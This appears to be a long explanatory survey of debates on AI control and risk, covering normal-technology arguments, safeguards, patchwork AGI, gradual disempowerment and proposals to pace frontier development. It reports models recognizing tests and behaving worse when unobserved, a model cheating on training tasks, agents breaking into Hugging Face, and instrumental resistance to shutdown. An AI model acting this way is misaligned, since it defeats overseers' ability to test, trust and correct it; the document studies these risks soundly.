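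They break progress into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals and firms adopt the products, and organizations and laws gradually change to make full use of them. In slides for a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan uses large language models as an example of a method and an AI code editor as an example of a product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and much later, software might adapt itself to every user.

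Each stage of developing and adopting AI has its own limits on speed. A program called AlphaZero learned superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took two decades because developers couldn't let unsafe cars learn on public roads. Factories got little from electricity until owners redesigned their buildings and jobs around it, almost forty years after Edison's first central power station. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

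Caution slows adoption most where mistakes do the most harm. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had done well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it "predicted" in testing were ones doctors had already spotted. Narayanan and Kapoor take such failures as a reason to expect slow adoption in medicine and similar fields. But hospitals were already using the tool when people discovered the fault, so the example also shows that a careful industry can install a bad system.

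#### Capability, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor think that the word "intelligence" confuses the debate. In their view, control depends on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their ancestors of 50,000 years ago but are far more powerful because they have better tools and knowledge. AI could likewise add to human power. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent than people who use AI.

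Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing without limit. For that to end in a loss of control, capability must turn into power, and that power must then be used against people. Researchers who fear superintelligence mostly concentrate on giving it the right goals, because they doubt that anyone could prevent a very capable system from gaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate instead on limiting the power, since they doubt that anyone can guarantee the goals.

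Companies have many ordinary ways to control an AI system. Most engineering controls fall between trusting the model's training and having a person approve every action. A person asked to approve everything would soon do so without looking, or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor. Take the system from the previous section that cuts a shipping company's fuel bill and might gain by disabling its off switch. Under the security principle of "least privilege", it would have access to weather data and engine settings but not to the computers that run the switch. A circuit breaker would halt it if a ship left its approved route. Software would make its changes easy to reverse, and auditors would compare the fuel it reported with the fuel the company bought. A simpler and more reliable AI could check its plans. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more human jobs will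 consist of this kind of supervision.

These measures would make tampering harder whatever a system's goals, but they have to hold against one that is trying to get around them. Narayanan and Kapoor think people with AI tools can keep up. They concede that in chess, where speed matters, a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think few real tasks resemble chess. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If more tasks resemble chess than they expect, people working with AI will end up accepting what it tells them.

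#### Would testing catch a dangerous system?

The usual example of a misaligned machine is the paperclip maximizer, an AI that takes an order to make paperclips so literally that it uses up the planet. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody would give such a machine that much power, because a system has to do well at unimportant decisions before an organization lets it make important ones. If a robot robbed a shop when asked to fetch paperclips quickly, the organization would stop using it that day.

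Learning from small failures works with a machine too simple to deceive people. A system waiting to make Bostrom's "treacherous turn" would pass every test and earn more responsibility. People would then learn nothing about the large failure from the small ones, because the system that could cause it would have avoided them. Narayanan and Kapoor know this argument and treat deception as an engineering problem. They argue that defenders can look inside the system, use other AI to detect lies, and rely on outside barriers if both fail.

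In January 2026, Amodei reported in *The Adolescence of Technology* that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognize some of the company's tests as tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered the internal workings of a test model to make it believe nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. This finding supports both sides. Good behavior in a test was partly a response to the test, as the pessimists had feared, but the researchers discovered this by looking inside the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The finding doesn't show whether the same technique would work on a system more capable than the people examining it.

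#### Resilience in place of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most nonproliferation policies, such as licenses, export controls on chips, and bans on publishing model weights. These policies aim to let only a few companies or governments build powerful AI, because a few would be easier to watch. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. Everyone would also depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect everyone, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

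They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm wherever it comes from. To counter phishing, for example, they would improve email filters and browser warnings instead of trying to build a model that refuses to write persuasive emails, since the model can't tell whether an email is meant for fraud or marketing. To counter biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA. They also want a free press, protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems, and more research on risks, because they consider catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show it to be zero.

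Most of those measures would help however AI develops. But Narayanan and Kapoor would also spread capable models widely, including by open release, and they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend doing it cautiously and being ready to change course, but a government that stops encouraging open releases can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

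### How the view changed

At first, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their position more than they changed it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had conveyed their goal, and that they should have stressed the role of resilience against slow, diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) challenged part of Kapoor and Narayanan's thesis in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He agreed with them about jobs but thought the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons might justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, again published with the Knight Institute. They wrote that their case about jobs depends on slow adoption but their case about misuse does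 not, since "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They therefore concede that slow adoption does not protect people from misuse, which depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders.

They also became more tolerant of restrictions. In 2025 they had listed export controls among the nonproliferation policies that governments should reject. In 2026 they called chip controls a modest measure on which reasonable people could disagree, and thought that testing models before release might give defenders useful time. But they estimated that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so restrictions could give defenders only that much time. Nuclear nonproliferation worked as well as it did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and AI needs nothing that is as hard to get. They admitted that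 resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and spend money, which the American federal government does badly. This is a serious weakness in their plan, because institutions that are too slow to restrict AI may also be too slow to prepare for it.

Their largest revision concerns recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they thought it might be possible but expected automation to increase gradually instead, and argued that even unlimited progress in methods would change society slowly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one that self-improvement might cause. He added that he was not losing sleep over it.

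In September 2026 Narayanan responded to a chart from Anthropic showing how much of its own research AI was doing. He wrote that software companies had already handed nearly all their coding to AI, but they still needed engineers and shipped products only moderately faster. He expects the same in research, with AI taking over any task that people can specify and people doing the hard-to-define work between tasks. He wants to keep this human bottleneck because it gives people places to intervene. "Full" self-improvement would remove it, and he called that kind of closed loop a better target for regulation than a model's size or intelligence.

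So Narayanan has kept his forecast about the economy and his preference for resilience, but he now names a way of *developing* AI that could break human control. The 2025 essay had located both the benefits and the risks mainly in deployment, and approved of regulators who focused on how people use AI. He still thinks that a self-improving system might not become superintelligent, because outside obstacles would slow it down. Critics reply that they have been worried about this kind of development all along. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the writer oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labor market of 2035. But she says it does not follow from gradual early effects that AI will stay like earlier technologies.

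#### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had not worked their way up from unimportant jobs to important ones. They were still being tested, so customers had not yet applied the checks they make before trusting a product. If serious harm can begin inside a developer's own computers, slow adoption offers little protection against it.

Resilience did better, since Hugging Face detected and contained the intruder itself, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the company's defenders wanted to use the best American models but could not, because the Trump administration had made companies limit those models' cybersecurity skills as a condition of release, so they used Chinese models instead. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned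 in 2025 that such restrictions would deprive defenders of useful tools while determined attackers found others.

Containing one attack does not show that people will contain the next. In 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises simulating a loss of control at a leading AI company and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. After the attack, OpenAI concluded that safeguards must work at the speed of the agents, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that superhuman speed matters in only a few tasks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses a term that the sociologist Charles Perrow coined for failures one should expect in complicated, tightly connected systems. Perrow's sense of "normal" is much less comforting than Narayanan and Kapoor's, because he thought such accidents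 were unavoidable in some technologies, including nuclear power, however many safeguards engineers added.

### Where a machine's drives come from

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, rejects the idea that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people evolved a drive for power along with their intelligence because their ancestors were social animals that competed for rank, and that engineers can build intelligence without that drive. LeCun often cites orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary and show little interest in ruling one another.

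In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun proposed a machine that predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses the ones with the lowest "cost". Engineers would fix part of the cost in advance, and the machine could not change it. The fixed part could include guardrails, such as a high cost for hurting someone, and the machine would look only for plans that satisfied them.

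However, instrumental convergence doesn't depend on a wish to dominate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee and can't do so if someone switches it off. When he and LeCun debated the point in 2019, LeCun replied that competent engineers would add new terms to the machine's objective whenever they saw bad behavior. That would work if the bad behavior appeared early and the machine let them make the change, but both conditions are in dispute. LeCun also offers his design, in which engineers write the objective, as a replacement for the language models that companies now sell, whose goals nobody writes in. It therefore provides little evidence about whether the present models are safe.

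Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells AI models, makes a different objection. He imagines AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and thinks it could arrive within a few years. He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He therefore accepts much of what the pessimists believe about AI's power, but disagrees with them about whether it would choose to take over.

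The pessimists, he argues, assume that a trained model single-mindedly pursues a narrow goal and picks whatever means serve it best. His researchers have found that models are stranger than that. In the first stage of training, a model trains on a huge amount of human writing and learns a wide range of humanlike characters, or "personas". Later training seems to select among these characters more than it installs a new goal. It can also teach a model *how* to do its work. A model with the habits of a conscientious engineer might cut the fuel bill by looking for better routes, without considering the off switch.

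Amodei still thinks such models could be dangerous, because training can produce destructive behavior in too many ways for anyone to list. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, take a moral idea to a murderous extreme, or develop something like paranoia. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, came to treat itself as a "bad person", and began to misbehave in other ways. The researchers solved this by telling it to cheat whenever it could, so that cheating no longer implied it was bad.

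They did correct that problem as it appeared. But few people would have guessed the fault or the cure in advance, and Amodei suspects that training contains many more such traps. He thinks they are especially likely when systems become more powerful than people, because a model then has many new options, including better ways to hide what it is doing. His remedies include training models on a written "constitution" of values and inspecting their internal workings. He also wants companies to monitor their models in use and publish what they find, and governments to pass laws for companies that won't. He thinks humanity's odds are good.

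Those who expect power-seeking reply that it doesn't require a single fixed goal. Any goal that lasts long enough to plan around gives a system some reason to avoid being shut down, and Amodei agrees that models are becoming more coherent so that they can finish longer tasks. Customers pay for finished tasks, so companies have an incentive to train models that let nothing stop them. Even if one developer's model is mild-mannered, another developer could build a ruthless and more effective one. In support of Amodei's view, having a reason to seek power doesn't mean a system will seek it. Most people know that more power would help with almost any plan they have, but very few attempt a coup. Researchers would need experiments to learn whether a model's character would stay as stable through much more training, and so far they have had only weaker systems to test.

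### Races and concentrated power

Narayanan and Kapoor regard a race to cut corners on safety as an old problem with known solutions. American steamboat, mining, meatpacking and garment companies all cut corners because workers and customers bore the harm from accidents. These races ended when regulation made the companies pay for it. In self-driving cars, they note, the most careful company, Waymo, took the lead, while Cruise fell behind after losing its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media companies were not rewarded for caution in the same way, because it is much harder to trace a teenager's depression to an algorithm than a crash to a car.

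Narayanan and Kapoor expect little racing between countries in the *use* of AI, because a country that deploys unsafe systems mostly hurts itself. They compare this with nuclear power, which never set off the kind of race that nuclear weapons did. Their argument holds for AI that misjudges loans or drives badly, but an AI that copies itself onto foreign servers harms people who had no say in the decision to build it, and no world regulator can make those responsible pay for the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, though rival governments have the strongest reason to hurry there. They recognize that one company might become so large that its accident "might take down civilization with it", and they treat this as a reason to prevent concentration.

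They argue that restrictions adopted out of fear of a single dangerous system could help create one. Licenses and bans on open models would leave powerful AI in a few hands. Those few developers might then give their systems more autonomy and more access to private data, believing that a well-trained model makes better safety decisions than its users do. LeCun made a sharper version of this argument in a public exchange with Tegmark in 2023, when he warned that if campaigns about extinction succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which he called the real catastrophe. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants one day, and he wants many open models for the same reason he wants many newspapers.

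Kokotajlo, who thinks superintelligence may be close, also fears an extreme concentration of power, but he expects it to come from one developer winning the race. LeCun's warning deserves the most weight if no developer can get far ahead, because rules that shut out competitors are then the likelier route to a monopoly. But if a small lead can grow into a decisive one, open competition could also produce a monopoly, with fewer safeguards along the way.

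Amodei is less relaxed about competition than Narayanan and Kapoor but shares their dislike of sweeping rules. He expects the commercial race to make it increasingly hard for companies to focus on controlling their models, and notes that the least responsible companies oppose regulation most strongly. In January 2026 he wanted to begin with laws requiring developers to disclose their tests and the problems they find, and to add stricter laws if the evidence justified them. This approach works only if the evidence appears while there is still time to pass those stricter laws.

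## The case that general ability will come from many systems

Some researchers expect AI to become general through many narrower systems that pass work to one another. A large hospital can treat almost any illness in the same way, although nobody who works there could do so alone.

### Drexler's comprehensive services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed an early version of this view at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), he starts from the way people make AI systems, which is through research and development. His argument has three steps:

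1. As AI improves, machines can take over more and more human tasks.
2. AI research consists of human tasks, such as designing a network or testing a trained model.
3. So machines will take over more and more of AI research, and AI will improve faster.

This is Good's loop operating across a whole industry, where better tools help to make better tools and no machine has to rewrite itself. Drexler calls the end point "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), a collection of services that together cover nearly every task, including building new services as needed. In the slides for a 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he wrote that the "C" in CAIS "does the work of" the "G" in AGI.

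Each service does a limited task with limited resources. An excellent translation service might need more knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology than any person has, but it takes in a text, outputs a translation and stops. If engineers train it to use little computation as well as to be accurate, they penalize any computation it uses for something else. It has almost no reason to resist shutdown, because its goal is only to translate the current text.

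Drexler also separates building a service from using it. The translator doesn't contain the machinery that made it, so it doesn't change after engineers test it. He would concentrate human guidance on applications, and thinks basic research into better algorithms could run quickly and safely with little human guidance. The second idea now looks like the weakest part of his plan, since Narayanan wants governments to regulate fast research loops with few people in them.

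Drexler expects a world of services to help people with bad intentions and to make dangerous self-modifying agents easier to build. But he thinks there would be little reason to build such an agent, because the services would already provide whatever it could offer.

### Why agents might win anyway

The standing objection is that people want agents. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, compares agents with "tool AIs", which give answers and leave people to act on them, as a map app suggests a route. Drivers want directions only so that they can arrive. A person who has to approve each action also limits the speed of the whole process. If approval takes half the time of each trade at a stock-trading firm, even an infinitely fast program can only double the firm's speed. In chess events that allowed computer help, people at first chose most of the moves themselves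 and later picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided the games.

Gwern thinks agents will be more intelligent as well, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from and how long to work on a hard question. An agent can also behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. *Tools want to become agents* similarly argues that the best plan a very capable tool could recommend may be to use the tool itself as an agent.

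Drexler's services are not all tools in this sense, since some are agents with limited jobs. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler over several months, challenges it more directly. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) argues that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, but weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

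Many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep revising his overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he couldn't see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the essay. Something must also combine the services for each new job. This overseer would need to know about many fields, plan far ahead and direct all the other services, so it might closely resemble the single agent that Drexler hoped to avoid. In Aguirre's example, a chief executive ends up doing nothing but approving her AI's advice. The owners then have a reason to replace her with the system and give it an open-ended goal, such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous.

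The objectors were right that there would be demand for agents. Developers train models to act by themselves because users want it and it makes business sense, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book. But customers mostly give these agents jobs with a definite end, such as fixing a program, which is still close to Drexler's picture. The resemblance will weaken if the jobs take months instead of hours and the instructions become vaguer.

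### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) adapt the idea to modern agents in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that each fall short of AGI but whose skills together cover nearly everything people can do. An agent that can't do a job well would pass it to one with more skill or a better tool. If no agent could do the whole job, one would split it into parts and delegate them. Agents might also buy skills from one another in a market, so the network could work without a central coordinator.

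Their example is a report on a company's finances:

1. Agent A, the coordinator, divides up the work.
2. Agent B searches for market news and the company's official filings.
3. Agent C, which specializes in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyze trends.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

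None of the four could produce the report alone. Even together they are nowhere near AGI, but the hypothesis is that the same division of labor could spread to cover almost all mental work. Such a network might also pass errors from one system to the next. If C reads thousands as millions, D will correctly analyze the wrong figures, and A will write a fluent summary of the result.

Some parts of the network could be people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a weaker form of patchwork AGI if the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow expert tasks or physical work.

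#### Cost and dispersed knowledge

Companies are trying to build general ability into one model, but a network of systems might get there first, partly because of cost. Suppose sorting an invoice costs ten cents with a frontier model and a tenth of a cent with a small specialized model. For a million invoices, a company would pay $100,000 with the frontier model or $1,000 with the specialized one, and it would choose the specialized one if the sorting was good enough. Many such choices would create a market for specialists and for software that routes work among them. In this view, AGI is a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents, with people mostly directing and checking the work.

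The other part is dispersed knowledge. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather everything that people know about their own circumstances, but that prices let people act on it anyway. An agent that works for a port might order fewer trucks for the day because a crane is broken. The price of trucking would then fall a little, and other agents could respond to the lower price without being told about the crane.

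The cost argument gives reason to expect many different models, at least while the best ones are expensive, but the argument from dispersed knowledge only gives reason to expect many agents, which could all run on one model. The port's agent and the trucking company's agent need different information and instructions, but both could be copies of the same frontier model.

#### Noticing that it has arrived

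A developer can test a model before releasing it, but a network of agents can form without a release at which anyone could test the whole. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. Its skills could accumulate slowly, or a better program for coordinating agents could suddenly make existing ones far more capable together. How fast this happened would also depend on how easily companies could connect agents. Shared standards make this easier, such as the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 to link models to outside data. If connecting agents took almost no effort, the network might grow faster than its safeguards.

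One proposed sign of general ability is a group of agents that routinely solves problems none of its members can, across enough fields to count as general. Another would be an "intelligence core", a stable cluster of agents that exchange a great deal of information. But an observer would need to see the traffic between agents, and those agents would belong to many companies with reasons to keep that traffic private.

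*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that human experts, including the chess champion Garry Kasparov, also depend on a huge store of patterns from one field, so it would be inconsistent to call them intelligent but not a similar machine. This is one reply to the objection that a collection of specialists is not intelligent at all. For control, though, what the network can do matters more than whether we call it intelligent.

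### Four layers of defense

Because no single safeguard is likely to be enough, Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers:

1. Market design: agents trade in a controlled environment with guarded connections to the outside world. Each has an identity that leads back to a legal owner, and puts down a deposit before taking on risky work. Circuit breakers slow or stop activity when it spikes.
2. Baseline agent safety: before an agent may enter, it must meet standards for alignment, resistance to manipulation and reliable shutdown.
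3. Monitoring and oversight: software watches for warning signs, testers attack the system to find its weaknesses, and independent human overseers have the power to step in.
4. Regulation: laws assign liability for what groups of agents do, insurers charge more for risky agents, and governments coordinate their standards and stop any group from gathering too much power.

They think a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can watch messages between agents more easily than read the inside of a neural network. Overseers would keep some alarm thresholds secret, since agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.

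They also acknowledge difficulties. The market is useful only if it affects the real world, but every connection to the real world is a possible route for harm. Agents could send human checkers more requests than they can read. Safety checks cost money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones unless customers paid extra for certified safety. Powerful people, or the patchwork itself, could capture the central controls and turn the safeguards off or use them as a weapon. Many of the measures don't exist yet. Companies already let agents work on the open internet, so governments would have to move an existing economy into the walled market.

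The layers also have to fail for different reasons. If each misses one dangerous event in ten, independently of the others, all four together miss one in ten thousand. But if the agents and the software that monitors them run on the same model, one blind spot could affect several layers at once, and the figure could be much closer to one in ten.

### A mathematical case for specialists

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to prove that a system of specialists will outperform a single "monolithic" model. Their first result is about the compromises a single model has to make between tasks. For example, a model might have one dial, and translate best with it set to 0 but do chemistry best with it set to 10. If both tasks matter equally, and mistakes are equally bad in both, the best compromise is 5, where the model does neither task as well as it could. Two specialists could each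 use the best setting for their own task.

The second result is that a group of specialists can need far less data than a single model. The number of examples a learner needs rises steeply with the number of dimensions in a problem (roughly, the features that can vary independently). Ignoring constants, a single model that faces D dimensions needs about (1/ε)^D examples to bring its error down to ε, while K specialists that each face d dimensions need about (K/ε)^d. If the whole problem has ten dimensions, each of ten specialists faces three, and the target error is 0.1, the single model needs about ten billion examples and the specialists need about one million.

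The derivations assume that tasks separate cleanly and that any small move away from a task's best setting makes performance worse. At first they also assume that the router, which assigns each job to a specialist, makes almost no mistakes. When Liao and colleagues add routing errors, they find that too many agents can be as bad as too few. This result assumes that each task depends on features no other task uses, so sending a job to the wrong specialist greatly hurts performance. Specialists also gain only if finer division makes each task simpler. Otherwise, the formula for specialists gives a worse result with every added agent.

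The proof's most doubtful assumption is that the single model cannot exploit any structure in the data, so it has to learn all ten dimensions as if every combination might occur. Real networks have billions of parameters and can learn which features matter for which task. Some large models, known as mixtures of experts, contain specialized parts and a router. Liao and colleagues say that these models fit the simplest case of their theory. If so, one system can have the advantage they attribute to many, and the proof doesn't settle whether one system or many will reach general ability first.

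They also acknowledge that current multi-agent systems often fail, and blame poor design. Design matters in their model because the agents' chances of success are multiplied together. If ten agents work in a chain and each succeeds 95% of the time, all ten will succeed only about 60% of the time. They recommend adding critics or votes at points where errors would otherwise spread.

### One model, a thousand copies

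In 2025 Tomašev and colleagues wrote that no individual model came close to the full range of human skills, and that most could not handle software tasks that take a person three hours. By May 2026 the best single models were well past that level. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours about half the time. The broadest systems on sale are single models, so the patchwork hypothesis has poorly predicted where breadth would come from. It has better predicted how companies would use these models. The agents that rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem divided the labor much as A to D do, but all 1,000 were copies of Fable.

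One model and its copies count as a single general system under the definition used so far, but whether they behave like one depends on the risk in question. Copies can have different information and goals. Two law firms could use the same model on opposite sides of a lawsuit, and each copy would argue for its own client using documents the other didn't have.

A thousand copies of one AI system tend to have the same faults. If a hidden instruction on a web page can trick one copy, it can probably trick the other 999. A second copy may catch a random slip by the first, but it is likely to share any blind spot. A thousand copies therefore give much less protection than a thousand systems that different developers trained in different ways.

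Copies can also coordinate easily. Tomašev and colleagues list this as an advantage, because agents that run on the same model are less likely to have conflicting aims and can exchange information very quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats copies of one agent as the extreme case of a group that works toward a shared goal. Their coordination would make them dangerous if that goal was bad. A company can be sure of shutting them all down only if it hosts them all.

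It is also unclear whether a single model counts as one system or many. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) compares a reasoning model's output to the transcript of a town hall meeting, and argues that intelligence has always been social. Its examples include a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy. In the paper's view, the accounting system was more intelligent than he was. The example shows how much a group can achieve, but also that people can spend their lives serving a system they don't understand.

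### How many systems could still go wrong

Agents can work against people without planning to. As Tomašev and colleagues point out, economists have found that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level by reacting to the market, without communicating. Agents could settle on other harmful strategies in the same way, and testing each agent alone would not reveal it. Agents that can communicate have more options, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated with one another.

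Drexler thinks collusion among AI systems is fragile. Developers can give the systems different knowledge and roles, have them compete to expose one another's errors, and keep them from remembering earlier dealings. These measures are easier to impose on a group that one organization designs than on an open market, where memory makes an agent more useful and many of the competing agents may be copies of one model.

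People could also lose control gradually, as the bank did when it handed its lending to a model, without collusion or any attempt by an AI to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including David Krueger, extend this argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and law, but also because these institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create and spread it. If AI can do most of this more cheaply, the institutions will have less reason to keep people satisfied.

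Governments that live on oil money are a rough precedent, because a government can more easily ignore its citizens when it doesn't depend on their taxes. The losses could also reinforce one another. Companies could spend the money they earned with AI on lobbying for weaker rules, while AI-made media persuaded voters that the rules were unnecessary. A firm or country that kept people in charge might fall behind those that didn't.

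People may notice the change and respond with the power they still have. They can tax AI companies, keep certain decisions for human beings and ask AI advisers to warn them. The argument does not prove that they would fail. But they would have to act while the change was still making goods cheaper and services better, and many would have to give up some of those benefits before the harm was clear.

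If there are many AIs rather than one dominant one, and one goes wrong, the others might stop it, much as a society contains its criminals. This depends on most systems being well behaved and on attack not being much easier than defense. Coming second in a race also matters less if the winner can't shut everyone else out.

But competition among many systems could slowly undo good alignment. Suppose half of all AI-run wealth belongs to systems that reinvest everything and grow by 20% a year, while the other half belongs to systems that spend something on people's welfare and grow by 15%. After fifty years, the second group would hold about 11% of the wealth. Laws could prevent this by taxing growth or requiring every system to contribute to people's welfare, but somebody would have to enforce them against the fastest-growing systems.

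Limits that stop any one AI system from overpowering the rest would also stop a well-aligned system from disarming a dangerous one. The question of whether one national AI project would be safer than several involves a similar trade-off.

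## The case for staying in the race and slowing its pace

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI say that people could lose control of AI, but are still building it. They argue that other companies and states will build powerful AI anyway, so careful developers should be among the leaders. In the autumn of 2026, they added that the leading developers should slow down together.

### Why a careful company would join a race

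Anthropic describes its existence as "a calculated bet", in a passage that Lawfare quotes. The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about it. How good the bet is depends on whether powerful AI is in fact coming regardless. One company's departure would change little if five rivals could build the same system a few months later, but much more if there were only one rival, or if the rivals were hurrying mainly because that company was ahead.

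A company at the front may also be able to raise everyone else's standards, which Amodei (2026) calls a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. Customers and journalists can apply similar pressure. A leading company's example carries more weight, but Amodei concedes that leading also speeds up the field.

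In a footnote he adds that a company can also race to the top from behind, though less powerfully. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this weakens the case for leading. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races at once, one toward superintelligence and one toward better safety. The second doesn't make up for the first if even the industry's best safety practices are far from good enough.

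There is some evidence that companies copy one another's good habits. In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then promised the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Mowshowitz says that both companies have let evaluators in but given them less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

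Whether others would build the technology anyway is a factual question, and people in a race have a motive to get it wrong. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders looks for rules that would help people in a race tell whether racing is the best path or "hubristic self-delusion". The Manhattan Project shows why such rules might help. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German atomic bomb. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no serious bomb program, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but almost everyone else kept working.

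### Why slow down now

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two developments had persuaded him that careful building was no longer enough. AI had been speeding up AI development since about the summer, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

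Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when many researchers called for one, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in interesting ways, so researchers could make good use of more time. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

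By "pacing" he means that companies continue to train models but take long enough to make each one safe, and that outsiders confirm it. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some agreements of this kind would need government support, since they raise legal problems.
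3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the co-founder wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily because laws take time to pass.

Amodei's argument makes the timing of a slowdown hard to get right. If companies slow down too early, they have nothing useful to study, and if they wait too long, the models they study may already be able to escape. He thinks the right moment has come, but the same reasoning would have justified continuing at every earlier stage, and a slightly more optimistic executive could use it to justify continuing now.

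### Five principles for a law

In Part 2, which he published on November 30, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News describes the five principles:

1. Risk assessment: a company would have to assess a frontier model's risks when it starts training the model and when it starts using it internally, as well as before release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
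2. Testing and auditing: a government agency or a licensed third party would test the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release and also its training or use inside the company.
3. Embedded evaluators: companies would have to admit them, which is voluntary at present.
4. A speed limit: after training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
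5. Pacing: if a model reached a set level of capability without safety and security to match, the authorities could stop the company from training or deploying it.

States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that carelessly caused harm would be liable even if it had followed the rules.

The speed limit, the most original of the five, is meant to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. La Nación reports that Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. The limit gives the company's researchers time to study the new model before it shapes the next one.

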